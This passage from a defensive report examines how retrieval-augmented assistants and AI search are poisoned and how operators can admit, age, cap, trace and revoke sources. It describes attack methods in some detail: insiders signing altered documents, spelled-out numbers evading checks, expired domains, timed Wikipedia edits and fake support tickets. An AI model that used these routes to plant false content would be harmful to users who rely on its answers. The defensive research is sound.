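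Half of ChatGPT's cited pages were therefore less than eight months old, which rules out a general waiting period of that length. A two-week delay would be compatible with all four medians. Moore and Dunne measured the age of pages, not domains, so a page published yesterday on a 20-year-old site counts as new. The figures come from about 101,000 citations with usable publication dates, all for questions about business software, where prices and features change often. Pages cited for news or medical questions could have quite different ages.

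The study also did not find a stable preference for new or old pages. Among the same 4,015 pages, older ones tended to receive more citations than newer ones before April 2026 and fewer during April, after allowing for other features such as length. Moore and Dunne treat the relationship as unreliable.

BGR reports that the marketing firm Ahrefs examined more than 1,000 blog posts cited by ChatGPT and found that nearly 80% had been updated that year. An update can be a small edit to a decade-old page, so this figure does not show how readily ChatGPT cites new sources.

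### Phishing pages among the links

The tests with invented subjects do not show whether bad pages can enter answers when a good page exists. Netcraft, a security company that sells protection against online impersonation, looked at such a case in June 2026. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports the results of asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. Each bank and retailer has an official site, so the questions were hardly data voids.

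The 2,905 responses contained 20,706 links. Netcraft classed roughly 58 of the links (0.28%) as malicious and found at least one in about 49 responses (1.7%). The first link in one Copilot answer led to a page imitating the login portal of the bank Wells Fargo. Another answer recommended a fake shop as the official website of the retailer Kohl's. Perplexity returned the most malicious results, though Netcraft doesn't give a rate for each service.

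The 1.7% rate is low compared with the results for invented topics, but a user who follows such a link may hand over a bank password. Netcraft's figures do not show how new the malicious domains were, so an operator cannot use them to work out how many a minimum-age rule would have removed. Netcraft attributes the problem partly to pages written to attract AI search, but it does not show that the pages it found were written for that purpose.

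Netcraft's 2025 research found that 34% of the 131 hostnames AI models suggested for 50 brands were outside the brands' control, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The problem then was mostly that models invented addresses that were parked or unclaimed, which an attacker could register later. The 2026 links led to live pages that attackers already controlled, so the drop from 34% to 0.28% does not measure improvement.

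### What outsiders cannot observe

These measurements don't show a service's internal rules. If the engineer's new page about his pump never appears in an answer, it may have dropped out at any step from crawling to citation, and he couldn't distinguish that from a deliberate delay for new domains.

Server logs could narrow the possibilities. Chen and colleagues used theirs to show that OpenAI's service downloaded certain file types but did not use them, which could not have been learned from the answers alone. But they gave the services each page's address, so their method skips the step where a search engine discovers a new site. A log from the WordPress site would have shown whether any crawler visited, but Liu and colleagues report only the absence of citations.

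When Doubao cites a post within an hour or two of publication, it cannot have applied a one-day wait to that post. It could still apply one to unfamiliar domains, or to questions about health and money, which the Fudan group excluded from its tests for ethical reasons. Doubao's frequent citation of ByteDance sites might come from a rule that favours them or from better access to their pages.

Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google also told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", BGR reports. Even if that figure is accurate across all searches, spam could still be common in answers to the rare questions for which a single new page can supply the whole answer.

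## Admission rules and withdrawal

If an operator keeps a poisoned document out of the corpus, it doesn't matter how high the document would rank or how strongly it would influence a model's answer. Admission rules range from spam filters that admit nearly every source to fixed lists that admit almost none. All of them sometimes let in bad documents, so the operator also needs a way to withdraw such a document later, along with everything else from the same source.

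| Admission rule | What the operator checks | What an attacker must obtain | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crawling with a spam filter | Text, links and other signs of spam | A domain or account, and text that reads normally | Web search, and AI search with its own index |
| Account or identity requirement | Control of an email address, phone number or company login | An account, opened or bought | Publishing platforms and closed corpora |
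| Quarantine with review | The document, before the system can retrieve it | A document that the reviewer believes | Closed corpora and platforms; too slow for the whole web |
| Signed provenance | A digital signature from a known publisher | A signing key, or the help of someone who has one | Closed corpora whose suppliers sign their documents |
| Approved-source list | Whether the source is on the list | A way to publish on a listed source | Closed corpora, and AI search on narrow subjects |

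### Spam filters, accounts and review

A general web search engine can apply a spam filter to every page because the filter needs nothing from the publisher. But a fluent page with a single false claim has few of the features the filter looks for, so the parts dealer's page about his pump seal would probably pass.

An account requirement checks who is publishing. The Fudan researchers found that an email address or phone number is usually enough to open an account on a public platform. An entry fee or proof of work (a small computation that the applicant's machine must complete) only adds to the money or computing time an applicant must spend. A company login is harder to get, since it normally comes with a job. It also lets the operator limit or revoke a named person's access after admission.

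Quarantine holds a document outside the searchable corpus until a reviewer approves it. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose four outcomes for a page: pass, pass with a note about the publisher's interests, exclude, or send to review. They apply the decision after retrieval, but an operator could use the same outcomes when deciding what to index. The score behind the decision combines four ratings between 0 and 1:

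S = (I · A · O · P)^(1/4)

I is the publisher's stake in the question, A is how strongly the page argues for one side, O is how much it hides the stake, and P is how independent it appears. Suppose a reviewer rates the dealer's page I = 1, A = 1, O = 0.75 and P = 0.5. The score is 0.78, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the page. If the dealer openly states that he sells the seal, O and the score both fall to 0, although his claim is just as false. The score is useful for identifying hidden interests, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the seal fits.

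In a pilot, two reviewers divided 200 real web pages between them. They could score 186, and the rule would withhold the 72 of these (39%) that scored at least 0.5. With those pages withheld, 19 of the 20 test queries still kept at least three pages. The 14 pages the reviewers could not score were unavailable, incomplete or at the wrong address, and would go to review. At that rate, a company that takes in 10,000 pages a month would have to check 700 by hand. The reviewers never scored the same page, so the pilot can't show how often they would have agreed. It also applied their scores directly, whereas a working system would need software to predict them.

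### Signed provenance and the insider

A digital signature ties a document to whoever holds a secret key. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if any character does, and signs the hash with the secret key. The operator checks the signature with the matching public key. An outsider who copies the publisher's style and logo still cannot produce a valid signature.

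*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this method to the collections that U.S. government agencies search when answering citizens' questions. Each document carries its hash, source, trust score, signing-key fingerprint, date and signature. The system strips invisible text before hashing and blocks a document if more than 20% of it was hidden. Trust scores range from 1.0 for laws and the Federal Register to 0.1 for unsigned material, with agency publications at 0.8 and public comments at 0.3.

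At retrieval, the system multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust score. A public comment with a similarity of 0.90 ends up at 0.27, below an agency guide with a similarity of 0.50, which ends up at 0.40. (The operator can also raise the trust score to a power to make it count more or less.)

Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions, with simulated signatures. The table gives attack success rates.

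| Attacker | No defence | Signature and hidden-text checks only | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who also knows the defences | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signatures did not stop attacks by insiders, because a dishonest employee with a valid key produces valid signatures. The full system stopped these attacks by comparing each new document with the existing ones. It looked for documents that covered the same subject as an authoritative text without matching it, had little support elsewhere, or lay far from the average text on the topic. These comparisons also stopped every attack by outsiders when Patil tested them without signatures.

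A later version of the paper gives reason to doubt the zeros in the last column. Patil generated 430 attacks that changed figures in real tax documents, and a check based on text similarity missed 81.6% of them. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 barely affects a comparison based on overall meaning. The later version's check extracts the figures and compares them directly, and it caught all 430 attacks. When Patil tried to evade the extraction, for example by spelling out numbers, detection fell to 69.1%.

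Comparing new documents with old ones could also penalise honest corrections, since the first notice of a changed tax allowance contradicts every older document that states the allowance. Patil reports no false alarms, but the error range matches what a count over the 200 questions would give, so the test may not have included any honest corrections.

An insider can avoid the checks on new documents by editing an old one. When Patil changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Storing the hash of every admitted document and requiring a new signature after any change would catch an unauthorised edit, but not one that an authorised employee signs.

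Patil also argues that attack success cannot exceed (1 − p) times the undefended rate, where p is the share of documents with valid signatures. If 99% had them, the rate would be at most a hundredth of the undefended rate. The argument assumes that an attacker's chances shrink in proportion to the unsigned share. They need not do so in a targeted attack, since PoisonedRAG succeeded on most questions with five texts per question among millions. An operator who signs 99% of a corpus but still accepts unsigned uploads therefore remains exposed to targeted attacks.

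Few publishers sign their documents today. Patil notes that the signing infrastructure does not yet exist for most government documents, although the Federal Register already has signatures. As a stopgap, RAGShield can accept a document because it came from the right web address, but it caps that document's trust at 0.5. This cap is too low for financial questions, which require 0.6, and for legal or medical questions, which require 0.8.

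### Approved-source lists

These minimum trust scores work much like approved-source lists that vary with the subject. Answers about the law can use only official publications, while answers about procedure can also use public comments.

With a fixed list, the operator chooses the sources in advance, and an attacker has to publish through one of them, which may not require breaking in. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *RAGtrap*, cite a study of two image datasets that consist of links to web pages. Some links led to expired domains, and registering those domains for $60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of each dataset. Domains on a fixed list can also expire, so the operator has to recheck who owns each one.

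The list also has to specify which parts of a site it covers. Approving a pump maker's domain may admit both its manuals and its customer forum, where the dealer can post. The list still excludes the retired engineer's page, however good it is.

### The overlap filter

Sung and colleagues measured a different kind of rule, which rejects a document if it repeats too much of the question. Because it depends on the question, the rule cannot run when a document enters the corpus. It acts between retrieval and the model, and decides which retrieved documents to pass on. They describe the measure in words, and one way to write it is

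C(q, d) = (total weight of the query words that appear in d) / (total weight of all query words)

Each distinct word counts once, and rare words have more weight. The filter goes down a list of 50 candidates, rejecting any document whose C reaches a threshold τ, until ten have passed.

For example, the words in the question "Which seal fits the P40 pump?" could have weights of 3 for "seal", 2 for "fits", 6 for "P40" and 3 for "pump". A document with all of these words except "fits" scores 12/14, or 0.86, so it passes at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.85. The manufacturer's manual, if it contains all four words, scores 1 and fails at any threshold.

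The researchers tried six thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95. At 0.95, the filter reduced exposure to poisoned documents containing the whole query from 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus to zero on both. It also affected legitimate results. Without an attack, ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact but halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, because NFCorpus queries are so short that a relevant document can easily contain every query word.

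The filter did much worse when the poisoned documents contained only four of the query's words.

| Threshold | SciFact: queries still exposed | SciFact: ranking quality without attack | NFCorpus: queries still exposed | NFCorpus: ranking quality without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 78.0% | 0.440 | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| 0.40 | 5.3% | 0.082 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

At 0.40, the filter removed nearly all the poisoned documents, but the search results were hardly worth having.

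Sung and colleagues call the rule "attack-matched" because it filters out documents that copy the query, which is how the researchers had written the poisoned ones. The rule is almost certain to pass such a test, so the result reveals little about an attacker who leaves out a few words. It reveals even less about one who relies on an ordinary article containing a false claim, which was often enough in the PoisonedRAG tests. RAGShield's similarity checks had the same problem when the attack altered figures instead of adding new documents. A convincing test would let the attacker adapt to the rule and would count the honest documents lost at the same setting.

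### Withdrawing everything from one source

Once an operator knows that a source is bad, they still have to find all its material. This is hard because retrieval systems usually split documents into passage-sized chunks and may not record who supplied each one.

When a chunk arrives, Kapelinski and Kreutz's system, RAGtrap, writes a signed record of the chunk's address, source, hash and time of entry. One index lists the chunks from each source, so the operator can delete everything from a given source and refuse anything further from it. Another index maps each chunk's hash to its record.

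To test revocation, Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents that each mixed clean text with three poisoned passages. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 chunks, of which 672 (52%) were clean. Revoking the attacker's source removed only the 618 poisoned chunks.

That perfect result is partly due to the set-up, in which all the poisoned passages carried a single attacker identity. If the dealer uses forty accounts, revoking one leaves the other thirty-nine. RAGtrap's sample record identifies a source by its web domain, and revoking a forum's domain would delete the posts of all its honest members. Records for forum posts therefore need to include the account as well.

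The overhead is low. Signing takes about 56 microseconds per chunk, and the records take up 575 MB per million chunks. With 4.4 million chunks in memory, deleting 100 of them through the index took 43 microseconds, compared with 208 milliseconds for a search through the whole collection. Deletion would take longer in a real deployment, which would also have to delete the chunks from a database and clear any stored copies or answers.

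Looking up a chunk's source works only if the text is identical to what the system admitted. When the researchers left the text unchanged, they traced 99% of 500 poisoned passages. The other five had also arrived, word for word, from a source labelled harmless, so the system did not assign them a source. When the researchers altered half of the passages to imitate text copied from an answer log or reformatted, the share they could trace fell to 50%. An operator can avoid most of this loss by logging which chunks the system retrieved for each answer and reading them from the store.

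### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

A user usually notices a wrong answer before anyone suspects a source. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which introduced the tracing method RAGOrigin, gives the example of an assistant that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The user reports the question and the answer, and the operator has to work out which documents caused the error.

RAGForensics, presented by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, traces poisoned texts by repeated retrieval. It fetches the top five texts for the reported question and uses a language model to judge whether each one encourages the reported wrong answer. It sets aside those that do and fetches again until it has five texts that do not. This also finds poisoned texts that originally ranked sixth or lower. If the system still gives the same wrong answer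 afterwards, the error probably came from the model itself.

In tests on three attacks and three question sets, the method classified 97.4 to 99.6% of texts correctly. It remained effective when attackers added the correct answer to a poisoned text or claimed that the text supported that answer. It cannot trace an attack that aims only to produce random errors, because the reported answers then contain too little information to identify the texts responsible.

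RAGOrigin combines a text's search rank, relevance to the question and influence on the answer into a score, then uses the scores to separate poisoned texts from clean ones. Kapelinski and Kreutz ran both methods with a small local model on the same 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned.

| Method | Poisoned passages found | Clean passages wrongly flagged | Model requests per passage | Time per passage |
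|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 96% | 13% | 1 | 1.7 seconds |
| RAGOrigin | about 100% | 1% | 2 | 0.06 seconds |

The 13% is far above the false alarm rate in the original tests of RAGForensics, which was at most 2.7% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, RAGtrap's lookup takes 79 microseconds and needs no model requests, but it only retrieves a recorded source and does not determine whether a passage is poisoned.

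In RAGForensics, the model is instructed to ignore whether the reported answer is true, a weakness that these tests do not cover. If the dealer reports a correct answer as wrong, the method would probably flag the honest documents that support it. An operator who deletes flagged documents automatically would then remove the ones the dealer wanted gone. Someone has to confirm that the answer is wrong before anything is deleted.

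Agreement among honest documents is also a problem for TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. TRACE raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across retrieved documents, and it needs no prior complaint. On ordinary clean results, 13% of its checks were false alarms. The rate was 39% where at least three honest documents supported the right answer, though that test had only 17 questions.

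RAGForensics and RAGOrigin identify whole passages as poisoned, which is too coarse when an attacker has added one sentence to a legitimate page. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) aims to locate the poisoned characters within a chunk, so that an operator could delete the added sentence and keep the rest.

### A company knowledge base

In a hypothetical example, technicians at a company that services water pumps use an assistant that searches employee files, customer support tickets and pages scraped from manufacturers' websites. A parts dealer wants the assistant to recommend his seal.

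Employees log in to upload files, and the system signs each upload. The record names both the uploader and the file's original author. Because a valid login does not make a file accurate, a second employee approves anything about safety or the choice of parts. Later edits need the same approval.

Any customer can file a ticket, so the account requirement excludes very few people. New tickets stay in quarantine until a support agent closes them, and then enter the corpus with a trust score of 0.3. For scraped pages, the company keeps a list of approved manufacturers that covers their manuals but not their forums. If a page has changed since the last visit, the new version waits for review.

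The dealer opens three customer accounts and files four tickets from each, reporting that his seal fitted perfectly. The agents have no reason to doubt the reports, so they close the tickets and all twelve enter the corpus. An employee then copies the tip into a repair guide, and a busy colleague approves it.

Some weeks later, a technician reports that the recommended seal leaks. The company checks the pump maker's drawing and confirms that the answer was wrong. According to its log, the answer used the repair guide, the maker's manual, two tickets from the first account and one from the second. The company revokes both accounts, which removes eight tickets, including five that the answer had not used.

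The company deletes only the passage with the tip from the repair guide, because the guide's recorded source is the employee, and revoking him as a source would delete years of good work. If the guide's record had listed the ticket it drew on, the company could have found the copied tip even without a complaint.

The company asks the question again. With the other documents gone, two tickets from the third account move into the top five, and the assistant repeats the false advice. A RAGForensics search would have reached these tickets on its next pass. At 1.7 seconds per text, each pass over five texts takes about nine seconds. The company revokes the third account, clears its stored answers and asks once more.

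A stricter admission rule could have prevented this. If the assistant had answered questions about parts using only sources with a trust score of at least 0.6, the rule would have excluded the tickets but not the repair guide. It would also have excluded the first honest customer's report that an approved seal had started to fail.

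## Ageing rules

At the pump company, weeks passed between the dealer's false tickets and the first complaint about them. An ageing rule is meant to make such a gap harmless by keeping a new source out of the results, or low in them, while people find out whether it is bad. This works only if someone can find out before the source has any visible effect.

### Delays and discounts

Either form of the rule multiplies a document's relevance score by a weight w(a), which depends on the source's age a. A hard delay of D days sets

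w(a) = 0 if a < D, and w(a) = 1 if a ≥ D

A gradual discount raises the weight over time, for example

w(a) = 1 − exp(−a/τ)

where τ, also in days, sets the pace. With τ = 30, a source has 3% of its full weight after one day, 21% after a week, 63% after 30 days and 95% after 90.

A discount acts like a delay whose length depends on the scores of competing passages. Suppose the dealer's page scores 0.90 for a question, and the fifth of the five retrieved passages scores 0.71. The page replaces that passage once the page's weight reaches 0.71/0.90, or 0.79, which takes 47 days with τ = 30. In a data void, where the fifth passage might score only 0.40, it takes 18 days. The discount is therefore weakest where a single false page can do the most harm, so an operator may want a minimum wait as well.

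Age can also count for very little. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scores 2,672 web domains with known credibility problems. The age score rises linearly until a domain is 20 years old, but it normally makes up 5% of the total. A newly registered domain therefore loses at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What a delay buys

Suppose an operator finds bad sources at a constant rate, catching half of the remaining ones every h days. When a delay of D days ends, the share still undiscovered is

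2^(−D/h)

If bad sources have a half-life of seven days, a 14-day delay leaves 25% of them, a 30-day delay leaves about 5%, and a 47-day delay leaves about 1%. If the half-life is 30 days, a 30-day delay leaves half of them.

A discount with τ = 30 protects less. If a source does harm in proportion to its weight until the operator finds it, the discount lets through this share of the harm:

1 / (1 + τ · ln 2 / h)

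The figure is 25% under the discount with a seven-day half-life and 5% under the 30-day delay. Under either rule, an honest source loses the equivalent of 30 days at full weight, but it may appear sooner under the discount.

### Detection during the wait

The seven-day half-life is an assumption, and the delay can lengthen it. Many reports come from users who notice a wrong answer, and a document can't cause wrong answers while the delay keeps the system from retrieving it. If these reports account for four fifths of detections, only the other fifth continues during the delay. The half-life then rises from seven days to 35, and 55% of the bad sources remain undetected after a 30-day delay, instead of 5%.

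Bad sources also differ in how easy they are to find. If half are crude, with a half-life of two days, and half are careful, with a half-life of 60 days, a 30-day delay leaves 35% of the total, nearly all careful. Domain names show this kind of variation. *DarkDNS* (2024) summarises an earlier study in which suspiciously short-lived domains ending in .xyz or .icu disappeared within a few days, while those ending in .top lasted longer.

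When a search engine holds back a new page, the page is still on the public web, where other services and their users may expose it if it is malicious. If every service adopted the same delay, none would get this help. A closed corpus may have no outside readers, so its operator could look for evidence of poisoning by running common questions with and without the waiting documents, then having someone review the answers that change.

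### Greylisting

Greylisting, a method of filtering email, is a well-measured example of a delay that works. The mail server answers an unfamiliar sender with a temporary error and accepts the message only if the sender tries again after a set wait, often five minutes. Evan Harris, who proposed the method in 2003, claimed in a message quoted in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003) that it was over 97% effective in his own tests.

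Supporters of greylisting expected it to work because much spam software never retries a delivery, and a spammer who does retry may be on a blocklist by then. In *Greylisting Still Works*, published on CircleID, John Levine checked the blocklist theory against a week of his own server's logs.

| What happened after the temporary error | Sending addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The sender never tried again | 3,803 | 35.8% |
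| The sender tried again only within the first minute | 3,345 | 31.5% |
| The sender tried again later and got through | 2,818 | 26.5% |
| The sender was on a blocklist by the time it tried again | 561 | 5.3% |
| The sender got through and a blocklist added it later | 89 | 0.8% |

The delay stopped two thirds of the senders because they gave up or tried again too soon, while detection during the wait accounted for at most 5.3%. Levine thinks that figure is probably too high. A reader, Brett Watson, objected that a blocklist has little time to react if most senders try again after five minutes. The logs therefore do not rule out a larger effect from a delay of several weeks.

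Pagani, De Astis and colleagues, in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, tested greylisting against 11 samples from four malware families, which together sent 93% of all spam from infected computers in 2014. Greylisting stopped every sample except those from the Kelihos family, which accounted for 36%. Kelihos kept retrying and got its messages through even when the researchers raised the wait from five minutes to six hours.

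The wait also affected legitimate senders. At a university department with a five-minute setting, only half of the delayed messages, some of which may have been spam, arrived within ten minutes. With the six-hour setting, two of ten large webmail providers stopped retrying before their test message was delivered. Pagani and colleagues recommend a very short wait, because spam software that retries will outlast a long wait anyway.

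Little of this benefit would carry over to retrieval. A web page stays on its server until the crawler comes back, so an attacker does not have to try again. Waiting a month also takes the attacker no more effort than waiting a day. An ageing rule for pages therefore depends mostly on detection during the wait, which had the smallest effect in Levine's logs.

### Blocklists of new domains

Some companies block their employees from visiting newly registered domains. Measurements of how risky these domains are come mainly from firms that sell the blocking tools, such as Palo Alto Networks. Its research team, Unit 42, reported in *Newly Registered Domains* that more than 70% of new domains were malicious, suspicious or unsuitable for work, based on 2019 data.

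That figure includes parked domains and sites with too little content to judge. Only 1.27% of new domains were outright malicious, used for malware or phishing, but that is about 18 times the 0.07% rate among the 10,000 most popular domains. A blocklist covering every new domain would block about 78 others for each malicious one. Estimates of the rate vary widely, and *DarkDNS* reports that the web company Akamai classed 20.1% of new domains as malicious.

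Ageing rules are well suited to stopping phishing because phishing attacks are quick. Unit 42 describes a fake Netflix site that was registered on 4 July 2019, began receiving visitors two days later and was active until 17 July. A one-month block on new domains would have covered that entire period. According to the same study, most malicious new domains last for hours or days, sometimes too briefly for any security company to detect them. A delay can protect users from such sites even if nobody ever identifies them.

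Vendors measure a domain's age from different events. Palo Alto Networks treats a domain as new for 32 days after registration or a change of ownership. DNSFilter, another blocking service, counts 30 days from the first visit it observes. An attacker who registers a domain and leaves it unused for two months therefore passes Palo Alto's rule but not DNSFilter's, though he might start DNSFilter's count early by visiting the site himself.

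English Wikipedia sets requirements for both account age and activity. An account normally has to be four days old and have made ten edits before it can create an article directly or change a semi-protected page. On some contentious subjects, the requirement is 30 days and 500 edits. An account cannot qualify by age alone, though making ten trivial edits takes little work. Most articles have no such protection, so Wikipedia relies on editors to notice and reverse bad changes to them.

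### Google and the sandbox dispute

Search marketers have argued for about 20 years over whether Google keeps new sites in a "sandbox", where they cannot rank well for some time. The oldest document in the dispute is a patent application, *Information retrieval based on historical data*, first filed in September 2003 according to the European Patent Office's record (2015). When the application became public, Search Engine Roundtable asked in *Sandbox Explained by Google?* (2005) whether it explained the effect.

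*Information retrieval based on historical data* (2005, Google Patents) covers many possible uses of age, several of which favour new pages. In one example, a page first seen yesterday with ten incoming links may score higher than a ten-year-old page with 100, because it is gaining links far faster. However, a sudden jump in links may also be a sign of spam, in which case the search engine may lower the page's score.

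The patent application suggests several ways to date a page, including when the search engine first found it, when someone first linked to it and when its owner registered the domain. It also mentions the time stamp from the page's own server, which would be a poor defence because the attacker may control the server. It further suggests checking how far in advance the owner has paid for the domain, since spammers rarely use a domain for more than a year. The application is not evidence that Google does any of this.

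Stronger evidence appeared in 2024, when Google accidentally published internal documentation for its search system. King (2024), in *Secrets from the Algorithm*, counted 14,014 attributes in it. One of them, hostAge, holds the date Google first saw any page of a host or domain. Hobo Web's *There is no Sandbox* reprints the full entry, which includes the sentence "These data are used in twiddler to sandbox fresh spam in serving time". A twiddler is code that reorders results after the main ranking.

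Google's spokesmen had denied that a sandbox existed. Gary Illyes did so in 2016, and John Mueller tweeted "There is no sandbox" in 2019 but later deleted the tweet. King presents the hostAge entry as proof that such statements were false. Hobo Web, a search consultant's site, argues that they were true because the entry applies only to new spam, not to new sites in general. It also cites a more careful answer from 2005, when Google's Matt Cutts said there was no sandbox but that the algorithm might affect some sites in a way their owners would perceive as one.

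Hobo Web's reading fits the wording better, because the entry mentions spam and a delay for every new site would be a much broader rule. The denials were still misleading if Google was holding back some new sites because of their age. An honest owner whose site Google's software wrongly flagged as spam could have faced the delay that the spokesmen said did not exist.

The leak does not show how the rule works in practice. It contains no scoring functions, and King warns that some attributes are no longer used and that nobody outside Google knows how heavily the others are weighted. The entry does not specify how long the delay lasts, how Google decides that a new site is spam, or whether the rule affects the pages Google retrieves for AI answers. Observing new sites from outside would not resolve much, because an honest site could rank at once under the rule, and a site that ranks badly may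 just lack links.

Because hostAge records the age of a host or domain, a rule based on it would miss a new post on an old forum.

### Ways round an age limit

An attacker can get around an ageing rule by waiting until a new source is old enough, or by publishing through one that is already old. The operator's best response depends on which date the attacker has exploited.

| Way round the rule | Date that misleads | What the operator could use instead |
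|---|---|---|
| Buying an expired domain | When the domain first appeared | When its owner or subject last changed |
| Registering a domain early and leaving it idle | When the owner registered it | When real content or regular visits began |
| Buying an account with a history | When the account opened | A sudden change in how someone uses the account |
| Opening a new account on an old domain | When the domain first appeared | When the account opened |
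| Adding text to an old page | When the page first appeared | When that passage first appeared |

The Google Patents text includes a defence against the misuse of expired domains. If the content of a domain, or the wording of links to it, changes sharply, the search engine can estimate when the change happened and ignore or discount the earlier links. A casino that took over a school's website would then lose the benefit of links to the school. The method is less useful if the buyer keeps to the old subject, as a parts dealer might after buying a defunct pump maker's domain.

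Some attackers register domains long before they need them. Unit 42's *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* reports that the domain controlling the malware in the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a software supplier, was years old before its heaviest use. Israel Defense's *Why hackers love old domains* reports that the same research found 3.8% of dormant domains to be malicious. That is three times the share Unit 42 had found among new domains in 2019, though the two samples may not be comparable. Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* acknowledges that the group's detector, which checks domains at registration, is limited by its focus on new ones.

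Accounts are harder to judge. The vendor that the Fudan researchers hired used accounts that had already posted about unrelated commercial subjects, so posts about another subject would hardly have stood out. A search engine that lacks a platform's account records could treat every post there as coming from a new source, but that would also delay posts from long-standing members.

The system needs a date for each passage because new text can be added to an old page. RAGtrap's records already include the time each chunk arrived, and an operator could use that to calculate the passage's age. A comment added yesterday to a ten-year-old thread would then count as one day old. But an insertion can move the boundaries of the chunks after it, so the system has to compare the text itself to avoid treating old sentences as new.

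Some unreliable sources are already old enough to pass an ageing rule. The domains in *CRED-1*, which lists sites for fake news, conspiracy theories and other unreliable content, have a median age of 14.0 years. Only two of the 2,672 were on Google's list of dangerous sites. Loth and colleagues conclude that age is a poor signal of misinformation, although it helps against phishing. A 30-day delay would have no effect on any of the domains whose age is known, because the youngest was nearly a year old.

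### Expired domains and timed edits in training data

Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of two image datasets. They studied training data, but both of their attacks exploit a gap between checking a source and using it.

The makers of the image datasets had looked at each linked image once, and anyone who used a dataset later had to download the images again. If a domain expired in between, a buyer could put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash of each image with its link, so that users could reject any image that had changed. But this also rejects harmless images that a site has resized or compressed.

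The other attack targeted Wikipedia snapshots, which are full copies of the site and a common source of training text. Wikipedia makes them on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make a false edit just before the copying program reached the article. An editor might reverse it minutes later, but the snapshot would keep the false version. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles this way if nothing else prevented it.

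"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles into a snapshot in random order, which makes it harder to predict when each one will be copied, or holding edits back long enough for editors to review them before they enter a snapshot. Holding edits back is an ageing rule applied to a change instead of a source. An operator who builds a RAG corpus from Wikipedia could do something similar by taking the latest version of each article that stood unchanged for at least a day.

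AI services that reuse stored pages also delay new content, but less predictably. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's service about 90 homepages that change often, and 65% of the answers came from copies more than an hour old, including 7% from copies more than a week old. This delays some bad edits, but only by chance. If the service saves a page while it contains a false edit, it can keep using that copy after the page is corrected.

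### Language models that prefer recent dates

Even if an operator records ages accurately, a language model that reranks the results may favour text that looks new. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested this with seven models from 2023 and 2024. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages, then ranked them again after the researchers added an invented publication date to each. The dates rose one year at a time, from 1926 for the first-ranked passage to 2025 for the last.

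With the dates in place, the average year of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. The average shift was small compared with the 90 years that ranking purely by date would have produced. Part of the shift may be noise, because the original top ten had the oldest dates and any reshuffling that brought in other passages would have made the list newer.

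Fang and colleagues measured the effect of dates more directly. They gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and asked which passage in each pair was better. When they then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models changed their choice in up to 25% of cases on average. Larger models were generally less sensitive to dates, but all were affected. Newer models may behave differently.

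Moore and Dunne found that the pricing pages Claude cited had a median age of 3.3 months, compared with 14.0 months for ChatGPT. In production, it is hard to tell whether a service cites newer pages because its model prefers them or because its search backend returns more of them.

Such measurements also depend on dates that publishers can choose. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares the age of pages cited by AI services with the age of Google's results, takes its dates from each page's code and visible text. The dealer can put today's date on an old page to get a higher rank from a reranker, or an old date on a new page to get past an ageing rule that relies on the stated date.

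An operator can reduce both problems by using only its own first-seen date for the discount and removing publishers' dates before the reranker reads the text. The reranker needs dates for questions about news or prices, and the operator can supply its first-seen dates for these. The model that writes the answer may still need the publisher's date, for example to tell a 2019 manual from its 2025 replacement, so a false date could still influence the answer.

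## Rate limits and caps on influence

Unlike an ageing rule, which a patient attacker can wait out, a cap can stay in force indefinitely. How much it restricts the attacker depends on what it counts, and especially on whether he can raise it by opening more accounts.

### Three ceilings

Suppose a system returns ten documents for each question. A rate limit lets each source add up to three documents a day to the corpus. A per-source cap lets each source supply at most two of the ten returned documents, and a cohort ceiling lets all new sources together supply at most three.

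The table shows what an attacker can achieve when only one of these rules applies and his documents outscore all others. With m identities, each counted as a source, he can add 3m documents a day under the rate limit. Under the per-source cap, he can hold 2m of the ten places, or all ten if m is five or more. Under the cohort ceiling, he can hold three places, regardless of m.

| Identities | Documents added in a week (rate limit) | Places held (per-source cap) | Places held (cohort ceiling) |
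|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 105 | 10 | 3 |
| 40 | 840 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 10 | 3 |

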